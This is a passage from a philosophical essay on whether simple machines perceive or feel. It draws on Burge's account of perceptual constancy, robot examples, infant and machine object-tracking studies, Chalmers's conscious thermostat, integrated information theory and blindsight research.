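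Suppose the robot estimates distance with a single camera, 1 m above the ground, and its program assumes that the floor is flat and that everything stands on it. The foot of a chair 2 m away appears about 27 degrees below the horizontal, and the foot of a chair 4 m away about 14 degrees below. If somebody puts the chair on a platform half a metre high, 2 m from the robot, its foot appears 14 degrees below the horizontal, so the program places it at 4 m. The chair still spans 14 degrees from side to side, so the program calculates a width of 1 m, twice the real width, and the robot makes a detour to avoid a metre-wide object 4 m away that doesn't exist.

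An engineer would explain the detour by citing the program's assumption, the platform that made it false, and the wrong width that resulted. The same assumption explains why the robot gets the width right on an ordinary floor. Burge finds this kind of explanation throughout vision science, but we don't seem to need anything like it to explain what the thermostat does.

Constancy also helps us decide whether a state like the thermostat's is about the room or only about the coil. The robot's width value stays the same when the angle at the camera halves, so it isn't tracking that angle. As long as the robot's assumptions hold, the value tracks the width of the chair, which gives us a better reason than we had with the thermostat to say that the state is about something outside the device.

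### Constancy and guesswork can come apart

Burge holds that sensory systems use constancies to deal with stimulation that could have more than one cause. Ganson and colleagues argue that a system can have constancies without receiving such ambiguous stimulation, and can receive it without having constancies.

One of their examples is a case that Burge himself treats as typical of perception. When a person looks at a nearby object, her eyes turn inwards until their lines of sight meet at it. If her eyes are 6.5 cm apart, the lines meet at an angle of about 1.9 degrees when the object is 2 m away and 0.9 degrees when it is 4 m away. The visual system receives signals about how far the eyes have turned, so it can work out the distance by geometry instead of guessing. The method stops being useful beyond about six metres. Burge objects that the geometry can't guarantee that anything is at the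 point where the lines meet. That is true, but the calculation is only meant to give the distance to that point.

A robot that measures distance with a laser can calculate an object's width from an angle and a distance, without assuming anything about the floor. If constancy is the criterion for perception, the robot perceives, but if perception requires going beyond the available data, it only transforms its inputs. Burge describes a similar case in animals as computation without representation.

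If depending on normal conditions is enough to count as making an assumption, every sensor makes some. The laser robot could then be said to assume that its light comes straight back from the nearest surface, which a mirror would falsify, but the thermostat could equally be said to assume that there is no candle underneath it.

Burge says a system shows distance constancy when it attributes the same distance to a red circle and a blue square, although they stimulate the eye differently. A range sensor gives the same reading for a red box and a blue one a metre away, so by this standard the avoiding robot has a constancy for each of its sensors. Ganson and colleagues deny that psychologists would call this constancy. A visual system with lightness constancy separates changes in the lighting from changes in the surface, and they see nothing comparable to separate when objects of different colours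 are at the same distance. They add that if constancy only required a response to stay the same while the stimulation changed, a person who could still detect the juniper in a slightly diluted gin would have a constancy of taste.

Burge thinks that taste, smell and the sense of heat are mostly not perceptual. Schwarz finds this hard to accept in *Review of Tyler Burge*, because a person's sense of temperature seems able to misrepresent how warm something is, and smells affect what people believe about their surroundings. He complains that Burge stipulates that such states have no content, without looking at the explanations in which content might be useful. The complaint is fair. If a person's feeling that the bath is hot can be inaccurate without any perceptual constancy, the lack of constancy can't be why the thermostat's coil lacks accuracy conditions.

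### The camera's white balance

Burge's mark may exclude too much of human sensation, and it may also apply to too many machines. Digital cameras adjust their colours to the lighting, and one simple method assumes that the colours in any scene average out to grey. Suppose a room lit by a warm lamp gives average readings of 200 for red, 160 for green and 100 for blue. The camera multiplies red by 0.8 and blue by 1.6, which makes all three averages 160, and a sheet of white paper in the picture comes out white. In daylight the averages are different, so the camera uses different multipliers, and the paper comes out white again.

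The camera even has a typical illusion. If an orange wall fills the frame and produces those same averages in daylight, it comes out grey. Some theories of human colour vision attribute the same assumption to the visual system. Yet few people would say that a camera perceives the paper.

Burge can reply that perception belongs to a whole individual. According to Coliva (2012), in *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity*, Burge places the calculations below the level of the perceiver but attributes their results to the perceiver as a whole. The whole frog, not a part of its brain, sees the fly and then turns and snaps. Ganson and colleagues report two reasons Burge gives for this view. The first is that psychologists present their theories as being about what animals perceive. The second is that they test theories of human vision against what people say they see, which would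 make no sense if the states belonged only to a subsystem.

The reply works against the camera, which does nothing with its corrected colours. It is less effective against a fruit-picking robot that corrects for the light in the same way, because the whole machine acts on the result when it drives to the red apples and leaves the green ones. Burge could still exclude the robot if, as Adams and Maher report, he requires every sensory state to have a biologically evolved function. But then the robot would fail to perceive because of its history, regardless of its constancies, assumptions or errors.

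### Whether the system can respond to its own errors

Adams and Maher think constancy isn't enough for perception even in animals. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body's core temperature has dropped, and it can go wrong by starting when the temperature hasn't dropped. Burge would call this a mere sensory response. Adams and Maher ask why a state should acquire accuracy conditions just because it has the function of indicating something further away.

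Burge answers that constancy separates what is in the world from what is happening at the perceiver's sensory surfaces, and that this is a basic way of telling reality from appearance. Adams and Maher reply that an image on the retina is as real as the chair that causes it. It isn't an appearance either, since by Burge's own account it doesn't represent anything. They also point out that a sphere has the same outline from every direction while a cube doesn't, and it would be odd if this made us perceive cubes but not spheres.

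They are right about appearance and reality, because a robot that calculates a chair's width doesn't treat the angle as how the chair *seems*. That leaves the more limited point that constancy helps determine what a state is about.

Adams and Maher's other objection starts from the imperfection of real constancies. People and animals misjudge sizes in predictable ways, and the size in the image affects their judgements. A robot with a similar flaw might give the chair a width of 0.5 m at 2 m and 0.45 m at 4 m. The mechanism that produces the second figure can't detect the error. Adams and Maher argue that an error counts as the system's own inaccuracy only if the system can change its behaviour in response to such errors. Otherwise we are judging it by an outside standard, as we do when we say that a window should be shut. They suggest that vervet monkeys may meet this condition, because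 there is some evidence that adults punish infants for false alarm calls.

Ganson and colleagues arrive at a similar requirement from Dretske's work on learning. Suppose a rat learns that white walls in a maze go with food, and starts to follow them. If they stopped going with food, the rat would stop following them, so what its sensory state indicates helps explain what it does. What a state indicates doesn't help explain a fixed response in this way, even if the state that triggers it has perfect size constancy. The chair robot's response is fixed, so if somebody fitted a lens that doubled every angle, the robot would make needlessly wide detours for as long as it ran. A robot that touched chairs with a bumper, compared the result with its calculations and rescaled them would meet the requirement. The tracking robot also meets it to a small extent, because it corrects its record when the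 ball isn't where it should be.

### Whether constancy is already in the light

Burge wants a sharp natural boundary between sensation and perception, but it is hard to draw one if some constant quantities are already available at the sensors. If two patches of wall are under the same light, and one reflects 80 per cent of it and the other 20 per cent, the ratio between the light from each is 4 to 1. That ratio stays the same when the light becomes ten times as strong, because the light from both patches increases tenfold. In 1994, the vision scientists David Foster and Sérgio Nascimento showed that ratios like this, in the responses of the eye's colour receptors, could in principle support a form of colour constancy.

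Size can work in the same way. If the chair stands on tiles 0.5 m wide, it covers the width of one tile in the picture at both 2 m and 4 m. A robot that responded to this ratio would behave as though it had size constancy. It would also be responding to a pattern in its own stimulation, though a more complicated one than the crude robot responds to when it stops at 10 degrees.

Burge can say that the ratio still doesn't determine what caused it. On tiles half the size, the same chair would cover two of them, and a robot that took every tile to be half a metre wide would get the chair's width wrong. But this counts as an error only if we describe the robot's state as being about the chair's width rather than the ratio. The same disagreement arose over how to describe the simpler coil above the candle. Constancy makes one description much more useful than the other, but it doesn't seem to produce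 the sharp boundary that Burge wants.

### From a width to a particular chair

So far, the robot has recovered a property, but tracking a particular thing is a different ability from having a constancy for one of its properties. If the robot calculates a size of 0.5 m at a distance of 2 m and again at 4 m, it may have detected one chair twice or two chairs of the same model, and the calculation doesn't distinguish these cases. Conversely, a system can follow one balloon across a room while the balloon shrinks to half its size.

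Burge thinks every perception involves a particular. A perceptual state has one element that singles something out and another that attributes a property to it, roughly as in "that, round". What it singles out depends on what causes the state. Perceiving a *body* requires more. According to Coliva, he holds that a visual system must separate a three-dimensional figure from its background, represent it as bounded and cohesive, and track it over time. He doesn't require it to track bodies that move or go out of sight, so the tracking robot does something his account doesn't demand.

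In *Consciousness*, Kuipers describes how a robot might perceive a thing rather than only register a quantity. His "tracker" is a set of pointers that keeps a symbol in the program connected to the changing part of the sensor data that comes from one target. If the tracker loses its target, it predicts where the target will be and tries to find it again. Tracking has three steps: predict, match and update.

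Suppose a ball is rolling at 0.5 m/s when it goes behind a sofa, and it stays hidden for 2 seconds. The program predicts that it will then be 0.5 × 2 = 1 m further on. If the measured speed could be wrong by 0.05 m/s, the prediction could be wrong by 0.1 m, so the program searches for a ball between 0.9 m and 1.1 m from where it disappeared. The camera detects one at 1.06 m, which counts as a match, so the program adds the reading to the old record. If it weights the prediction and the reading equally, it sets the new position to 1.03 m and raises its estimate of the speed slightly.

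If the ball stays hidden for 10 seconds instead, the program predicts that it will be 5 m further on, give or take 0.5 m. That search region is a metre long and could easily contain another ball. The longer the robot goes without detecting its target, the weaker a match is as evidence that it has found the same object.

### That ball, or whatever is there

Schwarz asks what a frog's visual state represents when a fly called Fred goes past. It could represent that Fred is passing, or only that some fly is. If we replaced Fred with a fly that looked just like him, the state's content would change on the first answer but not on the second. Schwarz thinks there are good reasons to prefer the second if we want a systematic psychology, though he regards the matter as open. He criticises Burge for choosing the first without argument.

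For the tracking robot, there are three candidates for what the record says once a ball has come out from behind the sofa:

- There is a ball at 1.03 m.
- The ball now causing these readings is at 1.03 m.
- The ball that went in is at 1.03 m.

If somebody has swapped the ball, the first two candidates are still correct and the third is wrong. Burge's account of what a perception singles out supports the second, since the new ball is causing the readings. But a robot could have a state like that without any memory. The record adds a link between what the camera detects now and what it detected earlier, and only the third candidate includes that link.

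The robot steers the same way whichever candidate we choose, so we can't use its steering to decide between them. Other uses of the record might help us decide. If the robot also reports how many balls it has seen, it will report one after the swap, when the correct answer is two. The most natural explanation is that it used the record as a record of one particular ball. We would have less reason to say this about a machine that only had to avoid tripping over balls.

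While the ball is out of sight, the robot isn't perceiving it. Schwarz raises this problem for Burge with a jumping spider that scans its surroundings and then takes a long detour to its prey, often losing sight of it on the way. He thinks Burge has to call the spider's continuing state a perception, because Burge gives the animal no other kind of representation. This isn't quite fair, because in the lecture that Barcellos translates, Burge mentions perceptual memory and perceptual anticipation, and either would fit the spider's state. The robot's record of a hidden ball would then be like a memory of something perceived, if the robot perceived the ball in the first place.

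### Infants and the hidden box

Psychologists have looked for something like this record in human infants, who can't say what they think is behind a screen. Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman (1985), in *Object Permanence in Five-Month-Old Infants*, used the fact that infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. They first showed infants a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. Then they placed a box behind it. In one event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped after 120 degrees, where the box would block it. In the other, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished.

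The infants looked longer at the full swing, although they had already seen it many times and the shorter swing was new. When the box was beside the screen, where it couldn't get in the way, this preference disappeared. The experimenters concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden box continues to exist and that a solid screen can't pass through it.

Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer (1999) offered a simpler explanation in *The Drawbridge Phenomenon*. They left out the first stage, in which infants grow bored with the full swing. Infants still looked longer at the full swing, but by about the same amount whether or not a box was in its path. This suggests that they just like to watch more movement.

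This weakens the original result without fully explaining it. A liking for movement should have affected the infants in 1985 wherever the box stood, so it doesn't by itself explain why moving the box to the side removed the preference. Even on the original interpretation, the experiment shows only that something about the box continued to affect the infants while it was hidden. Nobody swapped the box for another, so we can't tell from the results whether the infants kept track of that particular box or just of there being a box in that place.

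Researchers also disagree about whether such an ability is perceptual. Spelke has argued that we apprehend objects through a more central mechanism that takes over where perception ends, but Burge holds that vision itself can represent bodies as bounded, cohesive and continuous.

### Tests of artificial vision

Researchers have adapted the infant method for computers. In *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos*, Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a program that learns by predicting missing parts of videos. It predicts its own internal summary of those parts instead of their individual pixels. The researchers showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as a clip in which an object disappears while behind a screen. They counted an answer as correct if the impossible clip departed further from the program's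 predictions than the possible one did. The program scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, one set of computer-generated clips, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

Later that year, a group including some of the same researchers published IntPhys 2, a harder set with more complex scenes. Most of the models they tried scored around 50 per cent, while people were nearly perfect. Better models may well have closed that gap since, but the different results on the two sets show how much a score depends on the scenes. A high score also doesn't show that a program has a separate record for each object, since it could come from a general expectation that the coloured region on the left of a screen will be followed by a similar region on the right.

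Vision transformers, a common type of image-recognition network, divide a picture into small square patches. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Yihao Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network's internal states encode which patches belong to the same object. They trained a simple separate program to judge this from the states of two patches, and it was right more than 90 per cent of the time. How good that is depends on how often always answering "different objects" would be right, since most pairs of patches don't share an object. When the researchers removed this information from the network, its performance got worse, so the network was using it.

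That is more than the avoiding robot has, but the test covered only single pictures. Grouping the patches of one chair doesn't connect it with the same chair in a picture taken a minute later, whereas the tracking robot's record does. A system that combined grouping, constancy and tracking would come close to perceiving particular things in Burge's sense, setting aside his doubts about whether anything other than an animal can perceive.

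### Perception need not be felt

It could do all this without feeling anything. Burge's article *Perception* (2014) names two marks of mind, consciousness and representation, and deals only with representation. Coliva notes that, on Burge's view, perceptual states belong to the whole perceiver but aren't necessarily conscious.

In the interview with Muñoz-Suárez, he goes further and says that felt qualities don't represent anything in themselves. He compares them to meaningless sounds that acquire meaning when people use them in a language. Two people whose brains differ in the right way might both see a fire engine as red, although one has the feeling the other has when looking at grass. Both would perceive its colour accurately, because the colour they see depends on how they and their ancestors have interacted with red things, while the feeling depends mainly on the state of the brain.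 If he is right, we could establish that a robot perceives a chair, and even that it keeps track of that very chair, and still not know whether there is anything it is like to be the robot.

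## Whether registration brings felt experience

Burge allows for perception without feeling. David Chalmers argued that a thermostat, which perceives nothing in Burge's sense, might still have very simple felt experience.

### How Chalmers gets to the thermostat

In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What Is It Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers responded to Lloyd, a philosopher who had offered small artificial neural networks as models of conscious experience. Chalmers asked why Lloyd had stopped at networks, since a thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output. If five connected units can model experience, we should be able to learn something about it from one unit too.

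He then looked for something that conscious creatures have and thermostats lack. The ability to report experiences seems not to be required, since dogs and cats very probably have experiences they can't report. The ability to think about experiences also seems not to be required, since we seem to experience the edges of our visual field without thinking about them, and a dog might see things without being able to monitor its own seeing. Complexity seemed the wrong kind of answer to him. Life requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction require it. If experience requires complexity, that must be because complexity makes some further function possible, and we still have to say which one.

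After ruling these out, Chalmers looked at what happens when a person sees colours. The most essential part seemed to him to be that the visual system draws certain distinctions and makes the results available to the whole system for controlling behaviour. A thermostat does a little of this.

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers approached the question by going down a scale of animals. A mouse can make many visual distinctions, and each distinction it can use plausibly corresponds to a difference in its experience. Fish and slugs make fewer. If experience disappeared somewhere on this scale while perception was still fairly rich, it would have to vanish suddenly or fade faster than perception does. Chalmers thought it more natural that experience gets simpler as perception does, and that something like a thermostat has the simplest experience. His thermostat has three states, which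 lead to heating, cooling or neither, so it would have three different experiences with no further structure. Even our experiences of black, white and grey are too rich a comparison, because we see these colors spread over a visual field. He suggested imagining an unarticulated "flash", without any thought or concepts.

He added that any cut-off would be arbitrary. It would be odd if a system with *n* parts had no experience and one with *n* + 1 parts did. We can accept that there is no exact point at which a man becomes bald, but it's harder to accept that there could be no fact about whether a system feels anything.

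The eliminations don't show that a thermostat has experience. A fire can burn without wood, without coal and without gas, but it doesn't follow that oxygen alone will burn. Similarly, a dog may lack report and introspection but still have something else that experience requires and a thermostat lacks. One candidate is availability to the whole system, which is part of Chalmers's own description of what remains. When a mouse sees a cat, the information can affect whether it runs, freezes or stops eating, and what it remembers tomorrow, whereas the thermostat's coil can affect only one contact. That could be called the lowest degree of availability or no availability at all, and the argument doesn't settle which is right.

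### How far Chalmers commits himself

In the commentary, Chalmers called it "just possible" that thermostats have experiences, and in the book he found the idea not unreasonable, but he never claimed to have shown that it is true. More precisely, he preferred to say that experiences are *associated* with a thermostat, as ours are with our brains.

Chalmers's suggestion that a thermostat may have experiences depends on a speculative law, the double-aspect principle, under which information that exists physically also exists as experience. Without restrictions, the principle also applies to electrons and to rocks, which expand and contract. It also implies that many processes in a person's brain have experiences that are not hers, which Chalmers found harder to accept than a conscious thermostat. He considered limiting the principle to information that a system amplifies until it has large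 effects, or to certain kinds of active causation. He suspected that some limit exists, but that thermostats may still meet its conditions. He also allowed that simple systems might have only "protophenomenal" properties, which are ingredients of experience but not experiences themselves.

Chalmers's best reason for connecting experience with information comes from human judgements about colour. When a person looks at something red, the later stages of visual processing receive only a position on a few scales, perhaps red to green, yellow to blue and light to dark. They have no access to the wavelengths of the light or the firing of neurons. A system limited in this way could say that red and green differ, but not how. Information therefore helps explain why people find their experiences so hard to describe, and Chalmers proposed that the same information might underlie the experiences. But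 this reasoning doesn't support attributing experience to a thermostat, which has no later stage that receives the coil's state and reflects on it. The reasoning fits a law that links experience to only some information at least as well as one that links it to all information.

Chalmers is much more confident that no model of this sort *explains* experience. A diagram of a thermostat or a network explains how it tells two conditions apart and acts on the difference. Someone who understands this can still ask why any feeling comes with it, and a larger network doesn't answer that question because it only adds more discrimination and control. Chalmers therefore thinks that experience is a further natural property, and that laws beyond those of physics connect it to physical processes. He calls this view naturalistic dualism and holds it more firmly than any of his views about thermostats.

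### Searle on causal powers

Searle thought the conscious thermostat reduced Chalmers's theory to absurdity. In his 1997 review for The New York Review of Books, he reasoned that because brains cause consciousness through specific biological processes, anything else that causes it must have causal powers at least equal to the minimum that brains need to do so. He compared this to replacing a car's petrol engine with a diesel one, which must still produce enough power to move the car. He granted that a conscious thermostat is not a contradiction, but thought the one on his wall had too little structure to be even a remote candidate for consciousness.

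The comparison is sound, but we know what an engine has to do and can measure whether it does it, whereas we don't know which of the brain's powers matter for experience or how much of them is enough. Searle admits that the details are unknown, so his confidence about the thermostat comes from how unlike a brain it is. The theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette also doubts that thermostats are conscious. But in *Notes on Consciousness. (VIII) Is a Thermostat Conscious?* he complains that appealing to biology is circular here, because we don't know whether anything other than a brain is conscious.

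Searle's other, more useful objection is that "thermostat" doesn't name a kind of physical thing. Some thermostats contain a metal strip, others contain mercury, and a person could do the job by watching a thermometer and switching the furnace on and off. If experience depends on the physical processes inside a system, there may be no single answer to whether thermostats have it. Chalmers can reply that all thermostats have the same few information states, but a person watching a thermometer has many more, so even on his view we have to look inside the particular system.

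### Information for an observer

Brette objects that the information in a thermostat exists only for someone outside it. If an engineer replaced the temperature sensor with a random number generator that produced the same kind of signal, the rest of the thermostat would work the same way. The thermostat has only the signal, and an observer who can see both the signal and the room connects the two. Brette concludes that the thermostat can't be conscious of temperature.

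This is a good objection to the claim that registering temperature makes a device *experience* temperature. The device's state could still be about temperature, because on the function account a state's content can depend on things outside the device. The objection also doesn't show that the thermostat feels nothing. Brains also have to work with signals, and Brette's answer is that a brain models how its signals change and how they depend on its actions. He imagines a thermostat with a memory that could choose when to turn on the heat. It could discover that its signal changes some time after it acts, and changes back after a delay that depends on how long it acted. This would give it something like a concept of temperature from its own perspective. An ordinary thermostat can't learn this, because its action always follows its signal.

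Brette also argues that experience needs change. In the television series *Bewitched*, a witch twitches her nose and everybody else freezes until she twitches it again. They don't notice the interval, and he thinks they experience nothing during it. A thermostat that stays in one state for an hour would be in the same situation. Chalmers had also considered this possibility and left it open.

### What the parts do to one another

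Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues have developed since 2004, begins with what experience is like and asks what a physical system must be like to have it. *An Information Integration Theory of Consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) compares a person with a photodiode, a light sensor even simpler than a thermostat, when both face a screen that switches on and off. Both can tell light from dark, but presumably only the person sees them. Tononi argued that this is because the photodiode distinguishes only two possibilities, or 1 bit of information, while a person who sees a lit screen also rules out a blue screen, a checkerboard and every frame of every film.

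According to the theory, experience requires integrated information, written Φ, so the quantity of information alone can't settle whether a system has experience. *Qualia* (2009) gives the example of a camera whose sensor contains a million photodiodes. Together they can be in 2^1,000,000 different states, but each photodiode works independently, so cutting the sensor into a million pieces would lose nothing the photodiodes do together. To calculate Φ, one finds the cut that makes the least difference to how a system's parts affect one another, then measures that difference.

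Tononi once wrote, in a passage that *The Problem with Phi* quotes, that a photodiode "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness". In later versions of his theory, this depends on the wiring. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) describes a plain photodiode in which a detector responds to light and passes the result to an output, but the output doesn't affect the detector. Because the parts don't act on each other in both directions, the photodiode has no experience according to the theory.

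The other photodiode has a detector and a memory unit. The detector receives two light signals and one signal from the memory unit, and it needs any two of the three to switch on. If both lights come on, the detector switches on and then switches on the memory unit. At the next step, one light is enough, because the memory unit supplies the second signal. The detector and the memory unit therefore affect each other. Oizumi and colleagues calculated a Φ of 1 and concluded that this photodiode is minimally conscious.

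The device's experience would not be of light, because the detector's state constrains only the memory unit's past and future states, and vice versa. Oizumi and colleagues describe the experience roughly as "it is like this rather than not like this". It would be exactly the same if a temperature sensor replaced the light sensor and the rest of the wiring stayed unchanged. Tononi and Koch, in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* (2014), add that experiencing even the difference between light and dark would require many more internal distinctions.

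Under these 2014 rules, the plain household thermostat has no experience, because its coil moves the contact but the contact doesn't move the coil. A model with a magnet is a less clear case, because the magnet pulls on the coil once the contacts close, which gives the device a small loop. That model might have a minimal degree of experience, although it does the same job as the plain one. Another loop runs from the contact through the heater and the air back to the coil, but it belongs to the whole heating system and the room, and among overlapping systems only the one with the most integrated information counts under the theory.

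This result is awkward for the middle position. If the theory is right, a very simple device can have felt experience without being aware of the room or any other object.

### The theory in 2026

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) change the measure again in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*. They argue that a system can make a difference to itself only if more than one next state is possible for it. They begin with a single unit that keeps its present state with probability *p* and otherwise switches. They measure the alternatives open to the unit as −log₂ *p*, and the degree to which it favours one of them as *p* × log₂(2*p*). The unit's integrated information is the smaller of these two values.

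| Chance of keeping its state | Alternatives left open | Favouring of one state | Integrated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A perfectly reliable switch therefore scores zero. The photodiode with the memory unit would too, since each of its states determines the next, although Mayner and colleagues don't discuss it. A real device might score higher than the idealised one. Small random disturbances can make more than one next state possible, as can describing the device at a coarser scale, where many microscopic arrangements count as one state.

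Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Information Theory*, doubt that anyone can yet work out the answer for a real thermostat. The calculation requires the probabilities of a system's next state given only its present one. But at many scales of description, what a physical system does next also depends on its past, and then the formulas have no definite result. Researchers have computed Φ only for small idealised models. As a stand-in for Φ in patients, they stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record how varied and widespread the electrical response is. The response is reliably simpler in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking rest. Barrett and colleagues find this encouraging but point out that weaker versions of the theory and some rival theories fit this result too.

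Barrett and colleagues also disagree with Tononi and Koch about how far experience extends. Tononi and Koch held that a grain of sand has none. Barrett and colleagues read the theory as implying that every piece of matter belongs to exactly one conscious system at any time, although nearly all of these systems have almost no content, and they don't regard this as a problem. On this reading, a thermostat's matter always belongs to something with at least a trace of experience, but that something might be a tiny part of its coil rather than the thermostat itself.

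On this theory, a robot's program matters little. Tononi and Koch argue that simulating a brain doesn't produce experience, just as simulating a star doesn't bend the space around the computer. To decide whether a robot has experience, they would examine the physical connections between its transistors. They suspect that an ordinary computer breaks up into many small systems with low Φ. The tracking robot's record of the ball would make no difference unless it changed the physical connections.

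Critics object that this separates experience from everything a system does. *Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019), a paper on integrated information theory, describes how to match a system that has feedback with one that doesn't. The two systems give the same outputs, pass through corresponding sequences of states and are the same size, but Φ is positive for the system with feedback and zero for the other. Defenders of the theory accept such pairs because they think how a system works inside matters as well as what it does. But then no test of behaviour could show that they had assigned experience to the wrong system.

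### Workspaces and higher-order thoughts

Two other families of theories imply that the thermostat and both photodiodes have no experience. The psychologist Bernard Baars began global workspace theories, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed them. According to these theories, the brain's many specialised processes work mostly unconsciously and compete for a workspace with limited capacity. The workspace broadcasts the winning content to the other processes, so that the person can remember it, plan with it and talk about it. *A Map of Consciousness Studies* explains that Dehaene identifies consciousness with this kind of access, which makes a content reportable.

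A thermostat has no specialised processes that compete, and nowhere to broadcast a result. The photodiode and its memory unit form a loop between two parts, which isn't a workspace. The avoiding robot sends each distance reading straight to the motors. The tracking robot comes a little closer to having a workspace, since it can use the same record to steer, aim its camera and count balls, but nothing in its design makes records compete for a limited space.

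Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. A person consciously sees red if she sees red and also has a suitable thought that she is seeing red. That further thought doesn't have to be conscious, so, as Chalmers notes, the theory doesn't require an endless series of thoughts. McCarthy's thermostat has no beliefs about its own beliefs, so it doesn't meet this condition. Chalmers objects that the theory describes reflecting on an experience better than having one.

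These theories may exclude thermostats but still include other very simple machines. The tracking robot stores an estimate of how wrong its speed measurement could be and rejects readings that don't fit. Someone could describe this as monitoring its own perceptual states. *Consciousness & the Small Network Argument* (Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner, 2007) argues that very small networks can satisfy many theories of consciousness if we take the theories' conditions literally. A defender of such a theory must then either accept that these networks have experiences or add conditions, which tend to be based on features of human brains.

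Experiments on people haven't settled the matter. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium reported a test of integrated information theory and workspace theory, based on conflicting predictions that supporters of both had agreed on in advance. The group recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures, and the results went against important predictions of both theories.

### Evans's condition

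Gareth Evans's account of conscious perception leads to a similar conclusion about simple devices without relying on a theory of the brain. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he held that perceptual information becomes conscious only by feeding into a system that thinks and applies concepts. He allowed that such information can guide a creature's movements without being conscious, but for it to be conscious, the creature's thoughts and plans must also depend on it. Grush (2018) explains in *Understanding Evans* that by "information" Evans meant what a subject receives from an object through perception, memory or other people's testimony, which differs from Dretske's notion.

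A sound on the left may make an animal turn left. Evans thought evolution could have produced useful connections of this kind long before it produced anything that hears consciously. He supported this by imagining an adult who responds normally to sounds, even turning towards them, but sincerely denies hearing anything. We would have no reason to insist that she has auditory experience just because she moves appropriately.

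Both robots fail Evans's condition if they have no concepts. The condition requires only that a subject be able to think about the world on the basis of her experience. This is less demanding than a higher-order theory, because she doesn't have to think about the experience itself. But Chalmers's dog and human infants would also fail it unless they have concepts of some kind. Someone who is sure that a newborn feels pain will take this as a reason to reject the condition, or to restrict it to perception of the outside world.

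### Blindsight

Some people with brain damage resemble the adult Evans imagined. After surgery removed much of the primary visual cortex on one side of his brain, a patient known as D.B. said he was blind in most of the opposite half of his visual field. *Visual Capacity in the Hemianopic Field Following a Restricted Occipital Ablation*, by Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues (1974), reports that when he was asked to guess where lights were in the blind area, he reached towards them with considerable accuracy. If the stimuli were large enough, he could also tell vertical lines from horizontal and an X from an O. He said he was only guessing and was surprised to learn how well he had done. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight.

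Another patient, G.Y., had lost most of the primary visual cortex on one side in a childhood accident. In an experiment that Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey published in 2007, he judged whether a pattern had appeared in his blind field and then placed a small or a large bet on his answer. He was right about 70 per cent of the time. Someone who knew this would bet high every time, since he would win about 70 bets in 100. G.Y. bet high on only 48 per cent of the trials he got right. This suggests he didn't know when he had good information, although a cautious person might also bet low on a judgement he half trusts.

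Two strokes had destroyed the patient T.N.'s primary visual cortex on both sides, and standard tests found him completely blind. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues set out boxes, chairs and other obstacles along a corridor and asked him to walk down it without his stick (*Intact Navigation Skills After Bilateral Loss of Striate Cortex*, 2008). He walked around all of them, as the avoiding robot does, but he wasn't aware of having steered around anything.

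### Whether the patients see dimly

The philosopher Ian Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that patients with blindsight do have visual experience in the blind area, but that it is so poor and so unlike normal sight that they hesitate to call it seeing. One patient, G.Y., has compared a moving target to a shadow moving against a dark background. Another, D.B., sometimes spoke of a feeling that a shape was smooth or jagged.

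Phillips relies on the difference between how well a person can detect something and how willing they are to say they saw it. Suppose the evidence for a light in a patient's brain varies around 0 when there is no light and around 1.5 when there is one, each with a standard deviation of 1. If he reports a light only when the evidence exceeds 2.5, he will report about 16 per cent of the lights, and he will report a light less than 1 per cent of the time when there is none. If the experimenter instead shows him two intervals and asks which one contained the light, he can pick the interval with more evidence and be right about 86 per cent of the time. He would seem blind in the first test and sighted in the second, although his vision was equally good in both.

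This possibility was familiar before Phillips, and Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested it in *Is Blindsight Like Normal, Near-Threshold Vision?* (1997). They gave G.Y. a yes-or-no test and a test in which he chose between two intervals, using the same stimuli, and calculated his sensitivity in a way that corrects for caution. Sighted people were equally sensitive in both tests, but G.Y. was significantly more sensitive when choosing between intervals. Caution alone can't produce this difference. It might arise if his standard for saying yes shifted from trial to trial, because that would make his yes-or-no answers less consistent without affecting his comparisons. But the standard would have to shift much more in G.Y. than in the sighted people.

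Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau (2021) replied to Phillips, agreeing that some patients are aware of some stimuli and that caution may explain some of the experimental results. But they argue that caution can't easily explain all the main findings together. They emphasize that the patients' awareness, even if it isn't completely absent, is much worse than one would expect from how well they discriminate.

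That claim is more cautious than most descriptions of blindsight, and the evidence supports it better. Nobody measured T.N.'s awareness of each obstacle as he walked past it. The strongest results come from G.Y., who reports some awareness of some stimuli. They show a large gap between what he can do and what he says he experiences, but they don't establish that he discriminates well while experiencing nothing.

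### From patients to robots

If blindsight involves even some unfelt vision, registration doesn't always bring felt experience to the person who has it. A state in D.B.'s brain varied with the position of a light and guided his hand, which is enough for registration, yet he apparently felt nothing. Then a robot's skill at avoiding chairs is also poor evidence that it sees them consciously, since T.N., who also had blindsight, avoided them too.

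Chalmers holds that information which is unconscious for a person may still be experienced by some smaller system in the person's brain. He could therefore reply that something in D.B. experienced the light although D.B. didn't. The patients can't refute this, since they can report only on their own experience. But the reply doesn't help show that the robot itself is aware of the chair, because any experience might belong to one of its circuits.

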